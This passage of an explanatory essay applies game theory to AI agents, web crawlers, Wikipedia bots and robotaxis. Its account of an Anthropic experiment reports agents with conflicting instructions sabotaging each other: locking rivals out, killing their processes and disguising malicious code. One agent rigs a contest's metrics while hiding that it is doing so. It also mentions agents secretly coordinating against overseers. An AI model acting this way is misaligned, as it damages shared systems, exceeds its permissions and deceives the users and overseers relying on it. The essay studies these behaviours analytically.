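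Simulations of real cities show a similar turning point. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) combined GPS data on trips with routes recommended by Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. The services reduced carbon dioxide emissions in light traffic, but in heavy traffic the benefit shrank or reversed as more drivers used them. In an older simulation, *Integration of Information Patterns* (2017), apps moved cars from a freeway to smaller roads until travel times evened out, which happened when about 17% of drivers used the apps. Those smaller roads have traffic lights and stop signs and were not designed for so many cars.

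Evidence from actual streets is weaker. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) lists noise, road damage and danger near schools among the effects on residential areas, but relies on press reports. Rerouting also does not always harm residents. In a simulation of the Swiss village of Schattdorf, *Who Breathes the Detour?* (2026) found less nitrogen dioxide around homes when 5% of vehicles could change route every six minutes, and no further change at 10% or 15%. This result comes from a single run, and the village has several parallel streets.

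An app could plan all its users' routes together. The system in *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation* (2025) does this, and in simulated New York traffic it eased the worst congestion compared with sending each car along its shortest path. In the example, the best plan would send 15% of drivers down the side street, and their trips would be 11.5 minutes shorter than everyone else's. A rival app could win over the other drivers by showing them the side street, so competing apps also face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

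Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that when travel times rise linearly with traffic, as they do here, selfish route choice makes the average trip at most a third longer than it would be under the best plan. The ten agents on the shared server lost far more because they chose how much to use it, whereas each driver makes just one trip.

### Crawlers on public websites

Web crawlers also choose how much of a shared server's capacity to use. They collect pages to build search engines, train AI models or answer users' questions. In June 2026, Cloudflare CEO Matthew Prince published figures that put automated programs at 57.4% of requests for web content on the company's network, which handles more than a fifth of the web (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human*).

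The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) that the bandwidth used to download images and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of crawlers. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the traffic that used the most resources. People tend to read the same popular pages, which Wikimedia stores at data centres near them. Crawlers also read obscure pages, which have to come from the core data centres.

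This leaves less room for sudden demand from people. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many readers watched a long video of a 1980 debate, and some of Wikimedia's connections filled up for about an hour. Pages loaded slowly for some users, although Wikimedia had built its network to handle such surges.

Wikimedia may have contributed to the problem. An editor of *The Signpost*, Wikipedia's newspaper, replied that Wikimedia had offered no public bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so crawlers had no efficient alternative to scraping them. Mueller answered that crawlers also scrape text that is available in bulk, probably because their operators want one tool that works on every site.

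Wikimedia first responded with quotas. Under its 2025 policy, crawlers should download no more than two media files at once. In March 2026 it began limiting automated requests across all its projects, with higher limits for users who identify themselves, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026). About a third of requests had been unidentified. Identification is the weak point, because many bots that read Wikipedia in May and June 2025 posed as people, according to heise online's *Wikipedia*. Wikimedia also sells access to heavy users, including Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. *Mining the commons* criticises these deals as close to fencing off a shared resource for private gain.

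Cloudflare gives other websites similar choices. Its *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes how a site can let a crawler in for free, charge it or block it.

1. The crawler asks for a page.
2. The site replies that payment is required and names a price.
3. The crawler asks again and agrees to pay, or leaves.
4. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the site.

A crawler can also state the most it will pay in its first request, which saves a step.

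Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked training crawlers and AI agents from pages with advertisements. The default applies to new sites and to those of free customers who had not chosen their own settings. Lacsina reports in *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today* that search crawlers can still enter. Some crawlers collect pages for both search and training, so a site that blocked training risked disappearing from search results. On the same day, Cloudflare announced in *Have it both ways* (2026) an arrangement with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets sites refuse training and still appear in search.

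Some of the load benefits nobody and can be removed. Cloudflare now tells OpenAI when a page has changed, for example when a restaurant updates its prices, so OpenAI's crawlers don't have to keep downloading the same page. According to SecurityLab, Prince told investors in November that OpenAI pays for this service.

### Fees and quotas

If the ten agents sharing the server had to pay a fee of 44 cents per request, each would make six requests in equilibrium. An answer would then be worth 50 cents and cost 44, so each agent would earn only 36 cents in total, less than the dollar it earned when the server was overcrowded. The owner would collect $26.40. The agents gain only if the owner returns the money or spends it on something they value, such as a faster server.

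A quota of six requests gives each agent $3.00 without charging a fee, but it counts urgent and trivial requests the same. An agent can also get around the quota by posing as several users. Doing so gains the agent nothing under a fee, unless some users get in free. Most websites want to let people in free, so both the quota and the fee depend on telling people from bots.

Fees and quotas suit a resource that agents overuse. The 18 agents that chose the same branch name needed only a random number or a list of names already taken, and fees or quotas would not have helped them.

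## Agents with incompatible instructions

The agents that built a fantasy game together lost work to failed merges, but they all had the same goal. Suppose instead that two departments of a company share a program. One tells its agent to rewrite the program in Rust, the other tells its agent to use Go, and only one version can run. Each department values getting its preferred language at $60. A four-hour fight over the server costs each department $40, and if both agents give way, the departments toss a coin.

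| | Other yields | Other holds |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 30, 30 | 0, 60 |
| Hold | 60, 0 | −40, −40 |

This is Chicken. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each holds three times in seven, so they fight 18% of the time.

### Fights that last until somebody gives up

In Chicken each player chooses once, but an agent on a server can give up at any moment, and it loses more with every extra hour of fighting. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, a model the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced to explain contests between animals. The player willing to hold out longest wins, but both lose more the longer the fight lasts.

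Let V be the value of winning and c the cost of each hour to each player. Suppose the other player gives up at a rate of h per hour. Holding on for a short extra time t then costs ct and wins V with probability ht. In the equilibrium where both players decide at random when to stop, the cost and the expected gain are equal, so

h = c / V.

If winning is worth $60 (V) and each hour costs each player $10 (c), each has roughly a one-in-six chance of giving up in any hour. Either player can end the fight, so it lasts V/2c on average, or three hours. Together they spend an average of $60, the whole value of the prize. Lowering the cost to $1 an hour doesn't reduce this total, because the average fight then lasts 30 hours.

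Many agents have a goal that leaves out the cost of persisting. If the Rust agent's only goal is for the program to end up in Rust, c is zero in the formula, so h is also zero and the agent never gives up. In the Chicken table, the −40 becomes 0, so holding is never worse for the agent than yielding. An opponent that counts its costs and knows what it is facing should yield immediately. Two agents of this kind will fight until somebody stops them, and their owners will bear the costs.

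### Three copies of a model, three languages

Anthropic set up a standoff like this in 2026, inspired by behaviour it had seen in a real deployment. Anthropic gives no details of that deployment, so its remark is evidence that such clashes happen outside the laboratory, but doesn't show how common or severe they are.

In each run, Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to convert the same Python program, each into a different language, and told none of them about the others. Each copy worked from its own virtual machine, and the program was on a fourth. Anthropic observed each run for four hours and did 120 runs per model.

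Every model quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents began to protect their own work and sabotage one another by locking each other out, shutting down each other's programs and disguising malicious code as another agent's work. In the standard game of Chicken, neither driver can disable the other's car. An agent that can lock out its rivals doesn't have to outlast them, so it has a reason to attack early.

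Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds.

| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to continue |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to stop |
| Not settled | The conflict outlasted the run |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

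The truces usually began when an agent realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. The agents then left notes explaining the conflict, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. Some apologised. Anthropic attributes the older models' behaviour to their repeated failure to consider what the others were trying to do.

Some agents also considered the harm that continuing would do. One running on Mythos Preview considered revoking the others' access, which it called "potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed this against "an infinite deploy war" that would make the live system unusable, so its c in the formula was well above zero.

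The 98% figure counts only how each run ended, so it understates how aggressive Mythos 5 was. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out before reversing the lockout and agreeing to a truce. On a company's live system, the lockout could cause damage before the truce. The truces may also have been easier to reach because all three agents were copies of one model. A test with models from different companies would tell us more about how agents deployed by strangers treat one another.

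### A contest instead of a fight

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to test the three versions and keep the one that performed best. The Rust agent expected Rust to win and looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. In its reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded, abandoning their users' instructions.

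Accepting even a biased contest can make sense. In the example with two departments, the war of attrition is worth nothing on average to either side, while a contest that an agent has a 10% chance of winning is worth $6 to that agent. Conceding after a loss is harder, since the loser could start fighting again.

If all three users work for a company that just needs a program that runs, they should be pleased, because one fast version is much better than four hours of sabotage. If they are separate customers, two of them have lost what they asked for in a contest they never agreed to, when the agents could have asked them first.

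Agents can also cooperate when nobody wants them to. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, researchers in 2026 found agents that were meant to work separately coordinating during tests. These agents were playing a game of common interest with one another, and their only conflict was with their overseers. This makes it hard to decide how stubborn an agent should be. Anderson points out that training agents to resist exploitation by others may tie them more closely to their current goals. Such an agent would be less likely to abandon its task because a group wants it to, but more likely to get into a turf war.

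### Bots that undid each other's edits on Wikipedia

Wikipedia keeps a public record of its edits, so it is a good place to look for standoffs between deployed agents. Volunteers there run bots, which are programs that follow fixed rules to repair links, check spelling and remove vandalism. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) counted how often one bot reverted, or undid, another's edit in 13 language editions over roughly the first ten years of Wikipedia.

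On the English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots 105 times on average, while each human editor reverted other people three times. The typical gap between two bots' reverts was about a month, and some exchanges continued for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues warned that the higher count does not mean bots fight more. Bots make far more edits than people do, and reverts of other bots made up about 0.2% of their edits, compared with about 8% for people reverting people.

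Geiger and Halfaker (2017) went further in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, arguing that nearly all of these reverts were routine maintenance. For example, human editors added spaces around the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot called Xqbot updated an old link to match. Seven months later an editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the link back. DarknessBot's edit counts as a revert, but both bots were updating the link to match the article's title, and only the human editors disagreed about the dash.

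About 94% of reverts between bots in articles drew no response from the other bot, which makes them hard to call fights. Link maintenance accounted for about 96% of the total. On the English edition, Geiger and Halfaker identified only 1.39% as fights, though they probably missed some. They were not neutral, since both had contributed to Wikipedia for over ten years and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs it, but they published their data and code.

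They did find some real standoffs.

| Bots | Cause | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathbot and FrescoBot | Mathbot wrote certain links in a long form, and FrescoBot shortened them | 41 reverts, April 2010 to October 2012 | The developer changed the bot after somebody noticed |
| AnomieBOT and CyberBot II | A bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references, which AnomieBOT restored | 396 reverts on 15 pages in 2016 | The developer switched off CyberBot II and fixed the bug |
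| RussBot and Cydebot | An administrator updated one bot's instructions for naming a category but not the other's | Short | RussBot's developer corrected the leftover instruction |

The bots' developers didn't disagree about what the pages should contain in any of these cases. The third case is the closest to Anthropic's experiment, since each bot correctly followed an instruction that contradicted the other's. None of the bots had a rule for giving up. Each revert also used so few resources that more than two years passed before anyone noticed what Mathbot and FrescoBot were doing. Somebody would probably have intervened sooner if the reverts had used more.

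Another dispute over Mathbot did reflect a disagreement between people. Under Wikipedia's guidelines, articles shouldn't link directly to certain pages, but Mathbot's lists did. Other bots corrected the links, and Mathbot put them back. Its developer insisted that the links helped volunteers who worked on mathematics. Dozens of people argued about this for two months, writing 17,500 words. They agreed that Mathbot would follow the guidelines in the public lists and keep separate lists for the volunteers, so neither side had to yield.

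Most of the reverts that Tsvetkova and colleagues counted involved links between language editions. In 2013 Wikipedia began to keep these links in one central database, which left much less room for conflicting edits by bots. The researchers therefore believe that the pattern they found has ended.

### Driverless cars that wait for each other

Two cars that meet at a narrow gap also need one of them to give way. However, if both yield, neither gets through.

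| | Other waits | Other goes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |
| Go | 3, 2 | −10, −10 |

This is a variant of Chicken in which both cars waiting achieves almost as little as both going, but is far safer. In the equilibrium where both cars choose at random, each goes 20% of the time, so both wait 64% of the time and both go 4% of the time. If the payoff from a collision is -100 instead of -10, both wait 94% of the time, so designers who penalize collisions more heavily should expect more standoffs.

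The robotaxi company Waymo has had several standoffs between its own cars. On 6 December 2025, three of them blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco, and two appeared to have touched, according to ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco*. A Waymo employee came to the scene. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* quotes an expert who explained that each car acts independently to stay safe, which causes confusion when the cars face each other at close quarters. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes two Waymos that sat motionless at a junction in Miami Beach in 2026 until one turned right.

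These reports rely on bystanders' videos, which can't show how often standoffs occur. Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles, so the filmed cases are rare. But many others may have ended before anyone filmed them.

Waymo has made its cars generally less timid, aiming for "confidently assertive" driving because overly passive cars disrupt traffic, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). For example, they now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. Assertive driving should work well with human drivers who give way. When two Waymos meet, it only replaces some of the cases where both wait with cases where both start to move and have to brake. The two cars need a reason to behave differently from each other, such as a right-of-way rule or a random delay.

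In the summer of 2024, Waymo cars honked at one another in a San Francisco parking lot where they gathered between rides, sometimes at four in the morning. Waymo had programmed them to honk when another car reversed too close, a spokesperson told InsideEVs. The rule was meant for human drivers and worked on public roads. In the lot, the honking disturbed the neighbours but carried no penalty for the cars, so nothing led them to stop. NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* reports that the honking got worse when the cars bunched up. Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore* reports that Waymo updated the software at least twice without success, then released another update that it said had solved the problem.

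A company can also direct its cars as a group. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, some robotaxis blocked others. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is hard if the company's system treats each car as independent.

That solution doesn't work between rival companies. A passenger quoted in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) said that in November 2026, a Waymo turned into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with a Tesla Cybercab while a second Waymo pulled up behind the Cybercab. The Cybercab couldn't move until one of the Waymos did. Tesla can't update Waymo's software or give orders to its cars. The two companies would need a shared rule for which car backs up, or a way for their cars to signal what they are about to do.

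## Whether the classic labels predict what agents do

Every Claude model played the same game in Anthropic's standoff over programming languages, but the older models mostly fought, while Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce. The game's resemblance to Chicken would not have been enough to predict either outcome.

Researchers disagree about how well a game's classic label predicts what agents do. Some think that payoffs, information and repetition largely determine the outcome, whoever the players are. Others think that we can learn little about real agents from toy games, and that research should study the agents' own properties.

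### What each side can point to

Changing the game often changes what the same agents do, which is evidence that the game's structure matters. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs and Keppo and colleagues' language models both charged high prices when they valued future profits, and much lower prices when they gave those profits little or no weight. Among deployed systems, pricing software raised German petrol stations' margins only where the stations had competitors. Payoffs should matter even more over time, as owners replace agents that miss profits.

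The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives four reasons to distrust experiments in which language models play classic games.

1. The games are too simple to generalise from, and the results of more complex ones are hard to interpret.
2. Models respond to wording that has nothing to do with the payoffs, and they have probably read about the classic games in training.
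3. Current models are not very strategic, so apparent cooperation may just be incompetence that disappears as they improve.
4. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

The foundation would rather measure properties one at a time, across many tasks, and work out how each affects the outcome when agents interact. It lists 27 properties, including whether an agent keeps commitments even when doing so leaves it worse off and how easily others can exploit it. It would then use simulated games to check its predictions. The foundation concedes that the analysis could fail if the list omits or misdefines an important property.

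The two sides overlap more than this suggests. One of the 27 properties is how an agent discounts future rewards, which δ also represents in the formula for repeated games.

The best evidence for studying properties comes from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which tested 25 models on 38 games. The models coordinated at similar rates, between 62% and 85%, but their cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer explained more of this variation than its size or reasoning ability did. Cooperation fell in newer versions of OpenAI's small models, from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash models. Upgrading an agent may therefore change considerably how it plays the same game.

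### Stories about AI risks

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaced bare payoff tables with stories based on risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could cause harm. GPT-5.1 matched each risk to one of six two-by-two games and wrote the scenarios. In one, a defence minister must choose whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same choice. Each of 15 models advised both sides, in effect playing a copy of itself, and scored only if both copies chose the action that was best for the two sides together.

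In the first version, which had 2,009 scenarios, the models reached the best joint outcome 62% of the time overall, 44% in Prisoner's Dilemmas and 80% in Chicken. In the current version, which has 1,535 scenarios, those figures are 61%, 47% and 77%.

The table compares the first version's results with what equilibrium play would produce under the paper's example payoffs. If a game has several equilibria, the prediction uses the one where both players choose at random.

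| Game | Scenarios, current version | Best joint outcome, predicted | Average of 15 models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 | 0% | 44% | 2%, 93% |
| Chicken | 379 | 81% | 80% | 43%, 93% |
| Stag Hunt | 317 | 36% | 58% | 17%, 89% |
| Pure coordination | 180 | 50% | 87% | 71%, 95% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 141 | 48% | 48% | 21%, 65% |
| No Conflict | 28 | 100% | 100% | 100%, 100% |

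In No Conflict, the same action is best for both players whatever the other does, and every model chose it. The averages for Chicken and the Battle of the Sexes are very close to the predictions, but this is probably luck, because individual models were often far from the average and the payoffs varied from story to story. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prediction of constant defection was roughly right for Grok 4.1 Fast and badly wrong for Claude Opus 4.5.

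The scenario counts come from a catalogue of imagined risks that a language model sorted, so they do not measure how often deployed agents face each game. The quality check also affected the counts. GPT-5.1 wrote almost as many Stag Hunts (485) as Prisoner's Dilemmas (501), but only 317 of the Stag Hunts passed, compared with 490 of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. The Prisoner's Dilemma may lead partly because convincing stories about it are easier to write.

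Cobben and colleagues also looked for signs that models recognised the test, the foundation's fourth objection, and found them in only 9 of 2,666 records of the models' reasoning. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model could recognise the test without writing that down, and for half of the ten models they had only summaries of the reasoning.

### Payoffs set by prompts and training

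A payoff table predicts behaviour only if the players care about the numbers in it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four one-round dilemmas. Five of them defected almost every time, and the sixth, the older GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Yet two of the five often cooperated in Cobben and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma stories, where two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 both cooperated 73% of the time and two copies of GPT-5.2 both cooperated 59% of the time.

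One explanation is that the models' choices reflected more than their own side's interests in the stories. In the paper's example Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 3, mutual defection earns each 1, and a lone defector earns 5 while the cooperator gets 0. A player that values the other's payoff as much as its own would compare the combined payoffs instead, which are 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 when only one player defects, and 2 for mutual defection.

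| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6 | 5 |
| Defect | 5 | 2 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, so for such players the game is No Conflict. In Prisoner's Dilemmas and Chicken, putting numbers into the stories made models 6.2 percentage points more likely to reach a Nash equilibrium and 4.1 points less likely to reach the best joint outcome. The numbers seem to have drawn the models' attention back to each side's own payoff.

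If researchers can adjust the payoffs after seeing what an agent did, they can make game theory fit any result, so it doesn't predict what the agent will do. To make a prediction, they have to measure what the agent values before it plays, which is the kind of work the Cooperative AI Foundation recommends.

A model's overall cooperation rate is a poor measure of what it values. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated about 56% of the time in Affonso's tests, but both copies cooperated in only 9% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories. Repetition can explain the difference. Affonso's games lasted ten rounds, and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round but never in the last, when, as in a one-round story, the other player could not punish it later. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds, so it seems to value cooperation for its own sake, or else it doesn't reason backwards from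 the end.

GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any of the ten rounds of the plain game, yet both copies cooperated in 48% of the stories. Neither the label nor the cooperation rate in the plain game would have predicted that.

Reasoning before answering can also change how a model plays. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the three larger of four open models kept cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma when they answered immediately. When they reasoned first, one of them, Llama-70B, switched almost entirely to defection.

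Commercial agents are usually told something closer to "maximise profit" than to "advise the minister". The classic labels should therefore predict the behaviour of sellers and bidders better than these stories suggest, at least when the agents follow their instructions.

### Agents that misread the game

An agent can also aim for high payoffs and still play badly. Tewolde and colleagues describe cases in which GPT-4o identified one action as always better but chose partly at random to "stay unpredictable". Random play makes sense in rock-paper-scissors, but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

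In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues found a more general pattern in 1,224 ten-round games between five models, all now very old. GPT-4, the best of the five, earned 87% of the points available to it in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, but 80% in the group that includes the Battle of the Sexes. It did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma mostly by defecting, and never cooperated again with an opponent that had defected once.

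In the Battle of the Sexes, people often take turns getting their favourite outcome. When GPT-4 played with a simple program that took turns, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so the two matched only half the time. GPT-4 could predict the program's moves but didn't use the prediction. It coordinated better when Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

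Some of the apparent coordination in newer models also depends on the order of the options. The 87% result in Cobben and colleagues' pure coordination games came largely from models picking whichever option was listed first. When the researchers shuffled the options separately for each copy of a model, every model did worse.

The best recent models have mostly overcome the old weakness when they face a copy of themselves. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play one round without communicating, after telling each that its counterpart ran on the same model. They rotated the order of the options so that picking the first one would not help. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven types of game, and GPT-5.6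 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four.

GPT-5.6 Luna was weaker in the Battle of the Sexes, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about contributing to a shared good, scoring between 0.47 and 0.60. With the Battle of the Sexes payoffs of 3 and 2 used earlier, a score of 0.5 would mean matching 74% of the time instead of 48%. Several small open models scored below −0.5 when the two copies had to choose different actions, because both kept choosing the same one.

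It is less clear how well the leading models coordinate with strangers or in groups. The researchers left the two leading models out of the team tests because of the cost, and the open models did much worse in teams, especially with three actions to choose from. More reasoning may not help, since *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) found that making OpenAI's open models reason for longer did not improve their coordination without communication and sometimes made it worse.

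### Several games at once

An interaction can fit more than one label. GPT-5.1 matched each strategic risk in Cobben and colleagues' work to an average of about three of the six games, although it was instructed to be generous. An arms race is a Prisoner's Dilemma if each state most wants to be the only one with the weapons, but a Stag Hunt if each would rather have a treaty that both obey.

Agents can also play several games with the same opponent, and the combined outcome may differ from the outcome of each game alone. Suppose the two shoe shops from the first example also sell boots.

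| Daily profit per shop | Shoes | Boots | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undercut a rival that keeps its price high (T) | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Both keep prices high (R) | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Both undercut (P) | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Critical discount factor | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

If δ is 0.65, the shops can keep the prices of both shoes and boots high if each responds to any price cut by cutting both prices for ever. A shop that undercuts on boots then also loses its future profit on shoes. An analyst who studied each product separately would conclude that the high price can last for shoes but not for boots, and would be wrong about boots even though the labels are correct for each product.

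Two-by-two games leave out other features as well. If each player strictly ranks the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and only 12 are symmetric, meaning that both players face the same choice. The six games in the results table are all either symmetric games from this group or close variants in which players rank some outcomes equally. None of them covers a slow seller leading a fast one, a landlord dealing with a software vendor, or ten agents crowding one server.

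The order of the payoffs may not determine which joint outcome is best. In the first example of Chicken, two players earn 3 each if both yield, for a total of 6. If one holds and the other yields, they earn 4 and 1, for a total of 5. If the player that holds earned 6 instead of 4, the game would still be Chicken, but the total would be highest when only one player yields. Cobben and colleagues tested this by redrawing the payoffs at random while keeping their order. The best joint outcome changed in 67% of the draws for Chicken and in none for the other games.

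### Rules the designer can change

A label describes an interaction under its current rules, which the operator of a marketplace or server can change. Tewolde and colleagues measured how often models defect in a single round, then tried four ways of making cooperation worthwhile.

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with 80% probability after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players get a new partner each round and see that partner's recent record, with or without the records of the partner's own past partners.
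- **Mediator:** players can let a third party choose for them. For example, it might cooperate if everyone delegates and defect otherwise.
- **Contract:** players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which owners gradually switch to the models that earn more.

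| Rule | All six models equally common | After owners switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including past partners' records | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

This strongly supports the structural view, since the models and their instruction to maximise their own points stayed the same. It also weakens the Cooperative AI Foundation's third objection. The models mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs and by what the others would do in equilibrium, so their cooperation was not just a result of incompetence.

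But theory did not predict the differences between the rules. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain complete cooperation, as long as another round is likely enough for the rules that depend on future rounds. They also prove that constant defection is an equilibrium under each rule. How well each rule worked therefore depended on the agents' properties. For example, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator that had won the vote. Once owners had switched away from such models, mediators worked as well as contracts.

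The models handled reputation particularly badly, even though the mathematics supports using it. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with newcomers that had no record. Reputation also worked slightly better when another round was less likely, the opposite of what theory suggests.

Cobben and colleagues got smaller gains with a simpler method, adding text to their stories that said the players could exchange messages, sign contracts, make payments, face penalties or follow a mediator's advice. In the first version of the paper, this raised the share of best joint outcomes by 13 to 18 percentage points, though in the current version some of these additions backfire in Chicken. The gain ranged from one point for Llama 3.2 3B to 30 for Grok 4.1 Fast. Nothing enforced the new rules, so the test measures how models respond to a description of an institution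 rather than to the institution itself.

Rules that help agents cooperate can also help them collude, as Tewolde and colleagues warn. For example, the two shoe shops could sign a contract requiring a shop that charges $54 while its rival charges $56 to pay that rival $25. Each shop would then earn more by charging $56, whatever the other did, and their customers would pay the higher price.
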